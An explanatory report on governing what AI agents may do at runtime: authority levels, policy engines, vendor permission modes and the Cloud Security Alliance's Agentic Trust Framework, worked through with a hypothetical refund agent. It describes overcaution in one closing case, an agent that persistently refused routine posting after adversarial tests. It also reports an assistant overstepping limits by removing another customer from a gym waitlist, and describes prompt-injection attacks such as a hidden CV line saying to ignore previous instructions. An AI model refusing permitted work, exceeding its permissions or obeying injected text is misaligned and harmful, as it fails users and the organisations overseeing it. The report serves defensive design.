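# Controlling what AI agents may do at runtime: authority levels, enforcement layers and the Agentic Trust Framework

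## What an agent's permissions are and why they must be checked at runtime

An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses and carries out a series of actions to complete a task. Unlike a chatbot, which answers with text and leaves a person to decide what to do about it, an agent can look up and change records, send messages and pay bills itself. Organisations therefore have to decide what each agent may do, on whose behalf, and what stops it when it attempts something else. Security engineers call this access control, and two of their oldest rules still apply: give each program only the access it needs, and check every attempt to use a protected resource. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), a survey of the field, argues that both rules become harder to follow when the program chooses its own actions.

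A hypothetical retailer's refund agent reads customers' support tickets, looks up their orders, issues up to 20 refunds a minute of up to $100 each, and emails customers. It can also call a payments agent for help with moving money. The retailer intends it to refund a total of $2,000 a day, but neither limit enforces this. If the agent issued 20 refunds of $100 every minute, it would refund $2,000 in the first minute and $2.88 million in 24 hours.

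### From a ticket to a refund

Suppose a customer writes that her kettle arrived cracked and asks for her $38 back. The host, the ordinary program that runs the model, puts her message into the model's input together with the retailer's instructions and a description of each available tool. A tool is a function outside the model, such as a database query or a payment. Many agents discover and call their tools through a shared standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, cite a count of 177,436 agent tools that developers created in public MCP repositories between November 2024 and February 2026, a growing share of which act on the world.

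The model responds with a *tool call*, a structured request that names the order-lookup function and supplies the order number. The request is still only text. The host runs the function and adds the order record to the model's input, where it influences what the model produces next. The record shows a kettle at $38. The model then produces another tool call, to refund $38 on that order.

Before any money moves, the system must check that the agent is allowed to make this refund. A *permission* is a rule that allows a particular operation, in this case a refund of no more than $100 on an order that belongs to the customer who wrote in. An *enforcement point*, the place in the system that can stop or pass an action, holds the call and sends its details to a *policy engine*. The policy engine is software that checks a proposed action against written rules and decides whether to allow it, deny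 it or send it to a person for approval. The enforcement point passes the call to the payment system only if the decision is to allow it. This procedure is a *runtime check*. The model then receives a confirmation and drafts an email to the customer. Sending that email is another tool call, so it also has to be checked.

Most of this vocabulary is older than language-model agents. *Zero Trust Architecture*, a 2020 guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), already separated the engine that makes and logs each decision from the enforcement points that open or close the path to the resource. Language models add a requester whose next request nobody can predict with confidence. Surapani and colleagues conclude from this that a model's choice to call a tool can never itself authorise the call, so the system around the model must decide. They also distinguish authentication,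 which establishes who is asking, from authorisation, which determines whether they may take a particular action. For example, the refund agent can prove its identity and still not be authorised to refund $400.

### Capability, permission and autonomy

An agent's *capability* is what it can do, its *permission* is what it may do, and its *autonomy* is what it does without asking. Discussions of how much freedom to give an agent often confuse the three. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a framework from ExxonMobil staff, compares agents to employees, who may be able to do a task alone and still need a signature first. In this framework, an assessment of capability sets the maximum authority an agent can have, and a judgement about risk, reversibility and accountability then sets its actual level at or below that maximum. A better model therefore does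 not by itself justify more authority.

Designers also choose how much autonomy an agent has. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without user involvement, and treats it as independent of the agent's tools. An agent that runs unsupervised in the background all day with only a calculator has more autonomy than one that has a browser, a code interpreter and a file system but stops to consult its user before continuing.

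The refund agent's model can write a well-formed request for $400, so the agent has the capability, but the rules cap refunds at $100, so it lacks the permission. If the retailer required a clerk's approval for anything over $50, the agent would keep its $100 limit but lose some autonomy. Zheng and colleagues grade permission and autonomy on one scale, which is convenient for reviewers but hides a choice. An organisation worried about a tool can take it away or require approval for its use. Taking it away prevents the agent from misusing it, whereas approval depends on the attention of the person who gives it. An *authority level* is a named grade that sets both permission and autonomy by specifying what the agent may do alone, what needs approval and what the organisation forbids.

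Zhou and Zhang distinguish the tools an agent can invoke from those it is authorised to invoke, which developers often confuse. Putting a tool on the model's list only makes it available. In their account, the agent's authority comes from a user, who delegates part of their own authority for a task under stated conditions. The user cannot delegate more than the organisation's policy permits. An explicit approval can then allow a sensitive operation or widen what the user originally delegated.

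### Least privilege and zero trust

*Least privilege* means granting only the access that the task needs, for only as long as the task needs it. The refund agent needs the order behind the ticket it is handling, but not every customer's purchase history. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with partner agencies in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, gives everyday examples of violations: a calendar bot that can read everybody's meetings, and an email assistant that can write to any inbox.

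The principle is awkward to apply to agents because an agent can often reach the same goal by plans that need different access. In an example from Zhou and Zhang, an assistant preparing a report can process the records locally or use a hosted service, which would disclose them to another party. The access the task needs is therefore not determined until the agent has settled on a plan.

*Zero trust* is a security approach that trusts no user, device or agent by default and verifies access continually. NIST advises organisations to assume that an attacker is already present, and not to treat a request as valid merely because the requester logged in earlier. It gives the example of an airport, where passengers go through one security checkpoint and are then all treated as equally trustworthy in the terminal. NIST calls such an area an implicit trust zone and advises making it as small as possible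 by moving the checks closer to the resource.

NIST allows access to be granted session by session, and accepts that an evaluation may have happened "sometime recently" rather than directly before the transaction. That seems reasonable for an employee who opens an application and works in it for an hour. But the refund agent can make twenty payments in one minute of a session, and a recent identity check gives the retailer no information about any of them. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners are stricter and recommend a policy decision for each action.

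### Why a check at login comes too early

A check at login establishes who the agent is and what it may reach in general. This works fairly well for conventional software, because a service account (a login that belongs to a program) typically runs a stable program against resources that its developers chose in advance. An agent chooses its actions after login. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) bases its analysis on the *execution path*, the ordered record of the steps an agent has taken on a task. The model determines the number and order of these steps, and the steps themselves, as it works, and two runs on the same task can differ. On one run, the refund agent looks up the kettle order and pays the refund. On another, it finds two orders for the same kettle, reads the customer's old tickets and calls the payments agent. A reviewer could not have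 examined either path at login because neither existed yet.

Circumstances also change after a permission is granted. If a system checks an agent's permissions only at start-up, an attacker can exploit what the Australian guidance calls a stale "allow". The guidance gives a hypothetical example quite similar to the refund agent. An organisation runs an agent that triages support tickets, and adds a third-party scheduling component without thoroughly reviewing its privileges. An attacker compromises the component. Because the agent still relies on cached decisions, the attacker can use account-management functions that should require a fresh check for every request, and from there reaches neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds.

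An approval can go stale even without an attacker. Zhou and Zhang mention a queued message whose approval the user has since withdrawn, and a retry of an operation whose first outcome is unknown, which could make the refund agent pay twice. *AI agents behave like users, but don’t follow the same rules*, a Help Net Security report on a Cloud Security Alliance survey, suggests that many organisations have no continuous control over an agent once they have issued its credentials.

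The text an agent reads can also change what it does. *Prompt injection* is text in that material that the model treats as instructions. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview. Databases have a similar weakness, SQL injection, which developers can prevent with a form of query that keeps data and commands separate. David C doubts that language models will get an equivalent fix, because a model predicts the next token, or fragment of text, from all the text so far and has no built-in boundary between instructions to follow and data to process.

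Suppose the hidden line is in a support ticket and contains instructions to refund $100 on each of ten other customers' orders. A check at login would not stop these refunds, because the agent has logged in properly, its credential is valid and every refund is within the limit. The runtime rule that the order must belong to the customer who wrote in would stop all ten. But it would not stop a customer who hides instructions to refund ten of her own old orders. To stop those refunds, the policy engine needs more facts, such as whether she returned the goods.

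In both versions the agent is a *confused deputy*, a program with legitimate authority that is induced to use it for someone who lacks it. The attacker can be an insider. In another scenario from the Australian guidance, an employee outside the privileged IT group asks an update agent to install a security patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent has broad write access and does both.

Surapani and colleagues therefore classify prompt injection as a way to bypass authorisation. A mailbox or ticket queue needs protection, but it also lets strangers send text to the model, which may then act on that text with the user's authority. The remedy starts from Zhou and Zhang's distinction between informing a decision and authorising it. For example, an order record may supply the price of the kettle, but nothing in a ticket may raise the refund limit. David C reports a simpler rule from an online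 discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: while a model processes text from some party, its privileges drop to that party's. The rule is attractive but rather blunt. Customers cannot issue refunds, so on a strict reading an agent that reads their tickets could not issue any either. The retailer will have to accept some risk and limit it with narrower rules.

The retailer should instruct the model never to do these things, but Kaptein and colleagues explain why an instruction is not enough. It makes a forbidden action less likely but doesn't block the action if the model proposes it anyway. Their paper is conceptual and reports no experiments, though this point hardly needs them. They are nearly as critical of ordinary access control, which usually ignores an agent's earlier steps. An agent with permission to read a database and permission to send email can combine the two to leak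 the database. A runtime check that examines each call in isolation also ignores earlier steps, so it can miss the leak.

Agents can also overstep when no attacker is involved. In August 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) highlighted an ABC News report about an AI assistant that made unapproved changes in a gym's booking system. The assistant reserved classes outside the gym's permitted period and removed another customer from a waiting list, which it could not undo. The Directorate relates the case to specification gaming, where an agent achieves the stated objective in a way that conflicts with the user's intention. This is a single incident reported second-hand, but it shows that an agent can get the user the right result and still take a step it should not have taken. A check just before the removal could have stopped it, provided someone had written a rule that one customer's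 assistant may not alter another customer's place.

### The order of the work

These controls have a natural order of setup because later steps depend on earlier ones. The organisation first sets the agent's authority, perhaps using the Agentic Trust Framework, an open specification published through the Cloud Security Alliance in February 2026. It then issues credentials that carry only this authority, and writes the limits as rules that a policy engine can evaluate. The rules take effect only when an enforcement point applies them, so the organisation next decides where to place the checks, for instance in a *gateway*, a separate service that the agent's tool calls must pass through.

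Next, the organisation has to handle two cases that checking one call at a time can miss. The first is a chain of permitted calls that add up to something the organisation would forbid, such as the refund agent's twenty payments a minute. The second is *delegation*, where one party lets another act for it with some or all of its authority, as when the refund agent hands work to the payments agent. Some failures will get past all of these measures, so the organisation also needs a way to notice them, contain the damage and withdraw the agent's authority. It then tests the whole arrangement, and does so again whenever the model, the tools or the rules change.

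## Choosing an authority level

Published scales for an agent's authority measure different things, and an agent can be high on one and low on another. Most have three to six grades, running from an agent that only reads or suggests to one that acts alone. The idea is older than language models. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces it to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for the remote operation of undersea equipment.

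### The user's role

Feng and colleagues assign an agent a level based on its user's role. They describe how an agent with the same model, tools and computer would handle one request at each of five levels. The request is for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States.

At level 1, the user is an *operator*, who plans and does the research while the agent suggests search terms or summarises a report on request. At level 2, the user is a *collaborator*, who divides the work with the agent and can take over its share at any moment. At level 3, the user is a *consultant*, who comments on the agent's plan and findings but may be unable to edit them directly. At level 4, the user is an *approver*, whom the agent contacts only when it is stuck, needs a password or reaches an action that requires consent. At level 5, the user is an *observer*, who can read the logs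 and press an emergency off-switch.

This scale measures how often a person will be involved, but not how much damage the agent could do between those occasions. Even the top two grades may differ less in risk than they seem to. Feng and colleagues compare an agent that can earn revenue alone with one that needs a user's approval to do so. If the approval is a simple click, the risks are similar.

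The scale also assumes that the user is the right person to supervise the agent. Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever makes the initial request. For the refund agent, that is arguably the customer, who should not approve her own refund, so the retailer has to make a clerk the approver instead.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* proposes that an outside body issue *autonomy certificates*, each stating the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate with a given model, prompts, tools and environment. A new tool or environment can invalidate the certificate. To find an agent's level, an evaluator first runs it alone on a set of tasks, then adds user involvement step by step until its success rate passes a threshold. This test alone would be a poor guide to what an agent should be permitted to do, because an agent that lacks the skill to finish alone could get the same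 level as one designed to stop and wait for consent.

### Agency and autonomy in the AWS matrix

In November 2025 Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, published *The Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix*. It uses two measures: autonomy, and *agency*, the range of actions the system may and can take, which is close to permission. AWS illustrates its four scopes with an agent that arranges meetings:

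- Scope 1, no agency: the agent finds times when two colleagues are free, and a person books the meeting.
- Scope 2, prescribed agency: the agent proposes a time and sends the invitation once the user approves.
- Scope 3, supervised agency: the user asks for a meeting and the agent books the best slot without checking back.
- Scope 4, full agency: nobody asks. The agent learns from an automatic meeting summary that six people agreed to a session on Friday, and books it.

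AWS lists controls for each scope under six headings, including identity, logging and limits on agency. For instance, the organisation must verify the identity of the people who approve actions in scope 2, and the agent needs its own identity in scope 3. In the higher scopes, AWS expects people to approve fewer actions but put more effort into auditing and building the controls.

The boundary between scopes 2 and 3 matters most in practice, and AWS's *A governance framework for building trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) gives a test for it. If the system can change anything without a person approving that specific action, it belongs in scope 3 or higher. The refund agent pays $38 for a broken kettle without anyone's approval, so it belongs in scope 3 or higher.

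The refund agent may even belong in scope 4, because it starts work whenever a ticket arrives. But AWS describes scope 4 agents as having comprehensive access to systems, and the refund agent has only a few narrow tools. It fits poorly because the matrix raises agency and autonomy together, from none to limited, high and full. AWS accepts that an agent can have high agency and low autonomy, or the reverse, but the matrix has no scope for either. *Enhancing the Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix* (Huang, 2025), a reply on the Cloud Security Alliance's site, proposes a multi-dimensional approach instead.

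The test also covers only changes, so an agent that reads every customer's purchase history without permission would stay in scope 2 as long as a person confirmed each write. The original matrix was stricter because it also required human authorisation for access to sensitive resources. AWS uses the matrix to decide how rigorous the controls should be, and leaves enforcement to deterministic controls outside the agent.

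### Permission modes in coding agents

Coding agents edit files and run commands on a programmer's computer. Their makers grade authority by what runs without a prompt to the user. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* describes six modes for Claude Code, the company's coding agent:

| Mode | What runs without asking the user |
|---|---|
| Manual | Reads only |
| Accept edits | Reads, file edits and common file commands in the working directory |
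| Plan | Reads, plus exploratory commands that a classifier approves, where available |
| Auto | Everything that passes background safety checks |
| Don't ask | Reads and tools on a list set in advance; the software refuses the rest |
| Bypass permissions | Nearly everything; for isolated machines only |

The classifier is a second model that reviews proposed actions in the user's place. These modes cannot be ranked from least to most autonomous. "Don't ask", for example, permits little, but the agent never waits for a person, so it suits automated jobs whose needs are known in advance.

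OpenAI separates the two measures in Codex, its coding agent. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes a *sandbox mode*, which limits what commands can reach, and an *approval policy*, which determines when the agent must ask. A programmer can combine a read-only sandbox with a policy of never asking, which gives the agent very little permission but complete autonomy within it. The AWS matrix does not include that combination. In its own deployment, OpenAI does not allow the unrestricted sandbox mode. The agent may contact expected network destinations, may not contact blocked ones, and needs approval for unfamiliar ones.

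Two coding agents, Claude Code and Cursor, have moved their default authority level towards less human review. *Auto mode for Claude Code* (Willison, 2026) reports that Anthropic introduced auto mode on 24 March 2026. From version 2.1.283, interactive sessions in a terminal or the VS Code editor start in this mode by default. According to Cursor's *Run Modes* documentation, Cursor deprecated its "Ask Every Time" mode in May 2026 and made a classifier-based mode the recommended default a week later. Both companies warn that the classifier does not guarantee safety. If an organisation leaves the mode unset, a software update may change its agents' authority, so the organisation should set the mode centrally.

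None of the three companies relies on the mode alone. Anthropic's deny rules block an action in every mode, including the one that bypasses permissions. Cursor has separate protections for browser use, file deletion and files outside the project. OpenAI always requires approval for calls to outside tools that their developers have labelled destructive, so this protection depends on honest labelling.

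### Microsoft's rings and trust scores

Microsoft's scheme grades an agent by a score that its conduct can raise or lower. Its Agent Governance Toolkit, open-source software released in 2026, assigns each agent a trust score out of 1,000 and places it in one of four *execution rings*. mosiddi (2026), in *Agent Governance Toolkit*, a post on a Microsoft blog, gives these defaults:

| Ring | Trust score | What the agent may do |
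|---|---|---|
| 0, kernel | 900 or more | Use the full system and modify policies |
| 1, supervisor | 700 to 899 | Coordinate other agents and use more powerful tools |
| 2, user | 400 to 699 | Use standard tools within its assigned scope |
| 3, untrusted | Below 400 | Read, and run code only in a sandbox |

New agents start in Ring 3 and must earn more authority. The software blocks an agent in Ring 2 from performing a Ring 1 operation. Each ring also limits running time, memory, processor use and request rate. An agent's score gradually decays when the agent produces no positive signals, even if it was trusted before. mosiddi gives no decay rate or scoring formula. Organisations can change the number of rings, the thresholds and the limits.

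The scheme's advantages are that it gives a new agent little authority and can withdraw authority without waiting for a scheduled review. Its weakness is that it uses a single number to control different kinds of actions.

Suppose the refund agent has looked up 10,000 orders and issued ten refunds, all without a fault. If the attempts are independent and typical of future work, the highest fault rate *p* compatible with *n* faultless attempts, at 95 percent confidence, solves (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. This gives a rate of about 0.03 percent for lookups and about 26 percent for refunds. Pooling all 10,010 successes into one score would hide this difference. Neither rate accounts for an attacker who has not yet tried anything.

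The default rings make this problem worse. An agent in Ring 3 can only read or work in a sandbox, so its record when it moves up to Ring 2 will contain no payments unless the retailer sets up test payments in the sandbox. Pooling also weakens the response to bad conduct. Another part of the toolkit restricts an agent when more than 1 percent of its actions violate policy. An agent with 9,950 proper lookups and 50 forbidden refunds of $100 each would have a violation rate of 0.5 percent, so this rule would not restrict it even though the retailer would have lost $5,000.

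Microsoft took the idea of rings from computer processors, which reserve Ring 0 for the core of the operating system and run ordinary programs in Ring 3. But a processor's rings depend on a program's function, however reliably it has run. In Microsoft's default scheme they depend on an agent's score, and an agent that reaches 900 enters Ring 0, where it may modify the policies that constrain it. Obeying rules well is weak evidence that an agent is fit to write them, and an attacker who took over such an agent could remove every other limit. Coding agents handle this differently. Codex's default sandbox, for example, makes Codex's own configuration folder in the project read-only. An organisation that adopts the rings should not let Ring 0 agents change policies, whatever their score.

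Decay only partly solves the problem of old evidence. The refund agent's score could fall over a quiet weekend even though the agent hadn't changed, and a busy agent could keep a high score after its developers replaced its model. The certificates that Feng and colleagues propose handle the second case better because they lapse when the agent changes.

### One level for the agent or one for each type of action

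A single level is easy to record and explain. A security team with hundreds of agents can sort them by level and inspect the highest first. In an emergency, it can lower one setting instead of editing dozens of rules. AWS recommends that systems reduce an agent's autonomy automatically when they detect a security event, which is simplest if the agent has only one level. The Cloud Security Alliance's Agentic Trust Framework places each agent at one of four levels.

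Permissions interact, which is a better reason than convenience to grade the whole agent. A reviewer who grades each action separately may miss a dangerous pair, such as database access and email. Grading the whole agent at least prompts the reviewer to consider the combination.

However, a single level will be wrong for some of the agent's actions. If the retailer sets it low enough for payments, the refund agent will need approval even to look up a product, but if the level is high enough for lookups to run freely, payments will too. A single setting can also let a decision about one action affect all the others. In *Run mode not respected* (2026), a thread on Cursor's forum, a user complained that approving one command had changed the run mode for everything. The approval prompt contained a pre-ticked box that switched the agent to classifier review. The company conceded that the design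 was not clear enough about consent, but pointed out that risky commands would still face other checks.

*Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026), a design for software that runs agents, treats the permission mode as one of several inputs to a decision, along with file and network boundaries, the origin of the tool, the user's consent and the state of the session. This seems the right way to use a single authority level. The level can serve as a label for the inventory and a ceiling on the agent's authority, while separate grants specify what the agent may do for each type of action within that ceiling. The label should reflect the most dangerous thing the agent can do alone, as the AWS test does, not its average conduct.

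### What a level must state

"Supervised agency" or "Ring 2" means nothing to a payment system. Before software can enforce a level, someone has to specify seven things:

- **Actions.** The level names each operation the agent may perform. "Handle refunds" is too vague, because it could include changing a customer's bank details.
- **Resources.** These are the records, accounts or addresses on which the agent may perform the action.
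- **Argument limits.** These restrict the values in a tool call, such as the amount of a refund. They work best on a distinct field. Anthropic warns that rules about the text of a command are fragile: a rule meant to confine a download program to one website can fail if the agent merely puts an option before the address.
- **Cumulative limits.** These cap the total over a period, a customer or a task. A sample policy in mosiddi's post allows 100 calls a minute, but a retailer also needs to cap the sum of money.
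- **Approval conditions.** The level specifies which actions need consent, whose consent counts and when a request lapses. The same sample requires two approvals for deletions, with a time limit of 30 minutes.
- **Duration.** A grant may last for one action, a task or longer. In Claude Code, permission to edit files ends with the session, but a "don't ask again" answer for a command carries over to later sessions on the same project.
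- **The right to delegate.** The level determines whether the agent may pass any authority to another agent, and how much. Microsoft's toolkit allows a parent agent to pass on narrower authority than its own, never wider.

Existing access-control software can enforce some limits on an agent's authority. AWS's access-control service, for example, can make a permission depend on the time of day or the network address, narrow it for a single run of an agent, and set a maximum that no other grant can exceed. But a limit of $2,000 a day on refunds usually needs a rule in the payment system or the policy engine, because it depends on how much the agent has already refunded that day.

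For the refund agent, the retailer might write the following. The figures are hypothetical, but every entry refers to something software can check.

| | Reading | Refunding | Emailing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | Open the assigned ticket; look up an order | Refund an order to the original payment method | Reply to the customer |
| Resources | That ticket and orders belonging to its sender | The sender's orders with an unrefunded balance | The address on the sender's account |
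| Argument limits | One order number per lookup | Above $0, up to $100 and within the unrefunded balance | Standard templates; no attachments |
| Cumulative limits | 10 orders per ticket | $2,000 a day across all customers | 3 messages per ticket |
| Approval conditions | None | A clerk, for more than $50 or a second refund to a customer within 30 days | A clerk, for any text outside the templates |
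| Duration | Until the ticket closes | Until the ticket closes; each approval covers one refund and lapses after 24 hours | Until the ticket closes |
| Right to delegate | None | The payments agent may carry out the specified refund only | None |

The daily total enforces the limit the retailer intended from the start. However, a burst of false claims could use up the total and leave honest customers waiting until the next day.

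The approval condition limits the loss from the customer who hides instructions to refund ten of her own old orders. One refund of up to $50 could still go through unseen, but a clerk would have to approve the other nine. The retailer could have required approval for "suspicious" refunds instead, but then a program or person would have to decide whether each refund was suspicious. The email entries guard against a leak. Even if hidden text causes the agent to look up more orders than it needs, the agent can send only template messages, and only to the customer who placed those orders.

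This agent would be at level 4 on the scale of Feng and colleagues, with the clerk as approver, and in scope 3 or higher by the AWS test. Neither label includes the $50 condition or the $2,000 total, so the retailer has to keep the full table as the authoritative record and name a staff member who may change it. The agent should have no tool that can edit the table. If a developer later connects a tool for issuing store credit, the policy engine should deny every call to it until that staff member has filled in all seven entries.

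## The Cloud Security Alliance's Agentic Trust Framework

The refund agent's table sets out what the agent may do now. The Agentic Trust Framework (ATF) adds a procedure for deciding when the retailer should give it more authority or take some away. A new agent may only read and report. It rises one level at a time, and for each promotion it must pass five gates, which combine measured performance, security tests and the approval of responsible staff. ATF also sets 25 security requirements but mostly lets the organisation decide how to meet them.

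### Origin and status

Josh Woodruff developed the framework and set it out in a book in September 2025. He founded MassiveScale.AI, a company that helps regulated businesses adopt AI. The framework reached a wider public on 2 February 2026, when the Cloud Security Alliance published his article *The Agentic Trust Framework* (2026) on its website. The Alliance is a non-profit that publishes security guidance and runs certification programmes. Woodruff is a research fellow there and co-chairs its Zero Trust Working Group. Anyone may use and adapt ATF under a Creative Commons licence that requires attribution. MassiveScale.AI offers help with implementation, training and certification, so Woodruff has a commercial interest in the framework's adoption.

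On 29 April 2026 the Alliance announced that its AI security arm, the CSAI Foundation, was acquiring the framework. Woodruff transfers stewardship but continues to lead development under the agreement described in the Alliance's *CSAI Foundation Announces Key Milestones to Secure the Agentic Control Plane* (2026). The Alliance disclosed no price, according to Campus Technology's *Cloud Security Alliance Expands Focus on Governance and Assurance for Agentic AI*, and did not say whether the licence or the rules for contributions would change.

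The canonical text of ATF is on GitHub. Microsoft's *ATF Conformance Assessment* (April 2026) refers to version 0.9.0. Developers conventionally use a number below 1.0 for a text they still expect to change. The Alliance's later announcements give no version number, so an organisation that claims to follow ATF should record which text it used.

The Cloud Security Alliance's *Operationalizing the Agentic Control Plane* (2026), dated 22 June 2026 and released for open peer review, is the most recent step. It joins ATF to the *Agentic Control Plane*, the Alliance's name for all the means by which an agent's owner directs, monitors and limits it. The Alliance's *Securing the Agentic Control Plane* (2026) describes the control plane as the sum of the controls across a ten-layer reference architecture, rather than a product or a single layer. In the combined scheme, the architecture provides the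 structure, the control plane sets the direction, and ATF provides the working method. MAESTRO, a framework for identifying threats, supplies the risks that ATF's controls must address. A separate specification, Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM), covers checking each action before it runs. The Alliance discusses AARM in a companion paper also called *Operationalizing the Agentic Control Plane* (2026).

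### Five elements and 25 requirements

ATF groups its requirements into five elements, each with a plain-language question. The Cloud Security Alliance lists five requirements under each:

| Element | Question | Requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Who are you? | A unique, unchanging identifier; cryptographic credentials tied to it; a documented owner; a declared purpose; a machine-readable list of capabilities |
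| Behaviour | What are you doing? | Structured logs; a link from every action to an agent and session; a baseline of normal behaviour; anomaly detection; retrievable reasons for decisions |
| Data governance | What are you eating? What are you serving? | Checks on the format of inputs; detection of prompt injection; masking of personal and health data; checks on outputs; a record of where data came from |
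| Segmentation | Where can you go? | A list of permitted resources; a list of permitted actions; a rate limit; a limit on the impact of each action; a limit on cumulative impact |
| Incident response | What if you go rogue? | An automatic halt after repeated failures; a manual stop that works in under a second; cancellation of all sessions; reversal of actions where possible; a fallback to lower autonomy |

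Segmentation covers much of the retailer's table. Segmentation's last three requirements correspond to the refund agent's limits of 20 refunds a minute, $100 a refund and $2,000 a day. ATF is right to list the cumulative limit separately, since the other two alone would allow far more than $2,000 a day.

The identity element applies to each running instance of an agent. If the retailer runs two copies of the refund agent, each needs its own identifier so that the logs show which copy paid which customer. A reviewer can compare an agent's declared purpose with its list of capabilities. An agent whose declared purpose is refunds for damaged goods should not have a tool that changes delivery addresses.

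Under data governance, ATF has a requirement named "Injection Prevention", but its description asks only for detection. This matters because, as David C argued, prompt injection may never have a complete fix. Woodruff (2026) seems to agree. *Every RSAC Keynote Asked the Same Five Questions*, his article about a security conference, cites forthcoming work by Apostol Vassilev of NIST, which he describes as a proof that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. He concludes that organisations should expect prevention to fail, and says that three of the five elements (behaviour, segmentation and incident response) deal with what happens afterwards. That count is generous, because a list of permitted actions prevents actions rather than repairing their effects. His conclusion still holds for the refund agent, because a $100 limit in the payment system works even when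 the injection detector has missed the hidden text.

The one-second manual stop, or *kill switch*, is the only one of the 25 requirements that specifies a number. At 20 refunds a minute, the agent issues one every three seconds, so a slower switch would cost the retailer perhaps one more refund. The retailer could lose far more money before somebody notices the problem and decides to use the switch. Woodruff recommends testing the organisation's containment measures every quarter. Reversal is harder to promise because the retailer cannot simply take a refund back from a customer's card, and ATF requires it only "where possible".

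The Alliance's article presents the 25 requirements as a single list, but Microsoft's conformance assessment shows that version 0.9.0 of the specification grades them by authority level and separates mandatory requirements from recommended ones. An implementer therefore needs the specification itself to determine what a particular agent must have.

### The refund agent at each level

ATF names its four levels after jobs because Woodruff wants organisations to think of agents as digital employees who earn responsibility. The comparison makes the levels easy to remember, but it is limited because an employee remains the same person, while an agent's good record may come from a model that a developer has since replaced.

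| Level | What the agent may do | The refund agent and the $38 kettle |
|---|---|---|
| 1, Intern | Read, analyse, report and flag | Reads the ticket and the order, and flags the claim for a clerk |
| 2, Junior | Recommend and prepare actions, and carry out each one only after a person approves it | Prepares the refund and the email; a clerk approves both |
| 3, Senior | Carry out approved types of action alone and notify people afterwards | Pays the $38, emails the customer and notifies the clerk |
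| 4, Principal | Act alone within a domain, refer unusual cases to people and request temporary extra privileges | Manages refunds generally, and may ask to exceed $100 when a customer returns an expensive item |

An Intern agent may not send messages or start other processes, so at that level the refund agent could not acknowledge a ticket. The Cloud Security Alliance lists the remaining risks as disclosure of information, faulty analysis and wasted computing resources. For a Junior agent, it names approval fatigue as a risk, where people who review many requests stop reading them carefully.

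The retailer's agent appears to fit the Senior level for refunds up to $50, since the Alliance gives automated refunds "within limits" as an example of Senior work. Above $50, a clerk must approve each refund, so the agent is in effect Junior. ATF can accommodate this because a Senior agent acts alone only on *approved* types of action. The retailer can approve refunds up to $50 as one type and keep the rest under review.

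A Senior agent's notifications give the retailer limited protection. If a burst of false claims led the agent to pay 20 refunds of $50 each minute, it would reach its $2,000 daily limit in two minutes. A clerk who read the notifications after five minutes would be too late to prevent any of those refunds. The Alliance relies on both transaction limits and notifications at this level, and in this example the limits protect the retailer more than the notifications do.

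Coordination with other agents first appears among the Senior capabilities. So while the refund agent is a Junior, the retailer should send approved refunds straight to the payment system and not let the refund agent call the payments agent.

At the top level, the Alliance permits "dynamic boundary negotiation (within policy)" without explaining it. This could mean that the agent requests a wider limit and a policy engine decides, within a range that people have set, or that the agent adjusts its own limits, which would break the rule that a model can never authorise its own choices. An implementer should allow only the first. The retailer has little to gain from a Principal refund agent, because the extra freedom would help only with expensive and unusual cases, which a clerk should see.

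The Alliance matches each ATF level to one of the four scopes in the AWS matrix, but the match is only approximate. In ATF's example, the refund agent is a Senior, which corresponds to scope 3, even though it starts work unprompted, as a scope 4 agent does.

### The five gates

For each promotion, the agent has to pass all five gates in the Cloud Security Alliance's article:

| Gate | Intern to Junior | Junior to Senior | Senior to Principal |
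|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Performance | 2 weeks as Intern; availability above 99% | 4 weeks as Junior; accuracy above 95%; availability above 99.5% | 8 weeks as Senior; accuracy above 99%; availability above 99.9% |
| 2. Security validation | Vulnerability assessment; configuration audit | Both of these and penetration testing | All of these and adversarial testing |
| 3. Business value | Success metrics; a baseline; stakeholder sign-off | All of these and a calculation of return on investment | As for Senior |
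| 4. Incident record | No critical incidents | No critical incidents; completed root cause analysis; verified fixes | As for Senior |
| 5. Governance sign-off | Technical owner; business owner | Both owners and the security team | Both owners, the security team and the risk committee |

An agent therefore needs at least six weeks to become a Senior and 14 to become a Principal. Four weeks on a quiet ticket queue may produce too few cases to support a promotion, so promotion could take longer.

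An organisation has no reason to accept the extra risk of a more autonomous agent if the autonomy would bring no benefit, so a business value gate makes sense in a security framework. The gate can only block a promotion. Passing it cannot make up for a failed security test, since a profitable agent is no safer than an unprofitable one.

ATF's security gate requires adversarial testing only before promotion to Principal, which is too late for the refund agent. The agent already pays refunds on its own as a Senior and reads text from strangers from its first day. The penetration testing that ATF requires before promotion to Senior may not cover attacks through that text, because the Alliance does not define its scope. Testers who tried only to break into the retailer's servers or steal the agent's credentials would never put a hidden instruction in a support ticket. The retailer should test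 how the agent handles hidden instructions before it can pay anyone without approval.

Adversarial tests can have side effects. In *Securing the Agentic Control Plane*, a post with the same title as the control-plane paper, the Alliance's chief executive, Jim Reavis (2026), reports that one of the Alliance's agents went through repeated adversarial tests and then persistently refused to post to a community platform, as it had routinely done for weeks. Reavis calls this "safety overfitting" and says the agent attributed its refusals to the tests. A model's explanation of its own output is weak evidence, and Reavis does not describe the tests or what the agent retained from them. If retained text caused the refusals, an organisation could avoid the problem by testing a copy of the agent and then discarding the copy.

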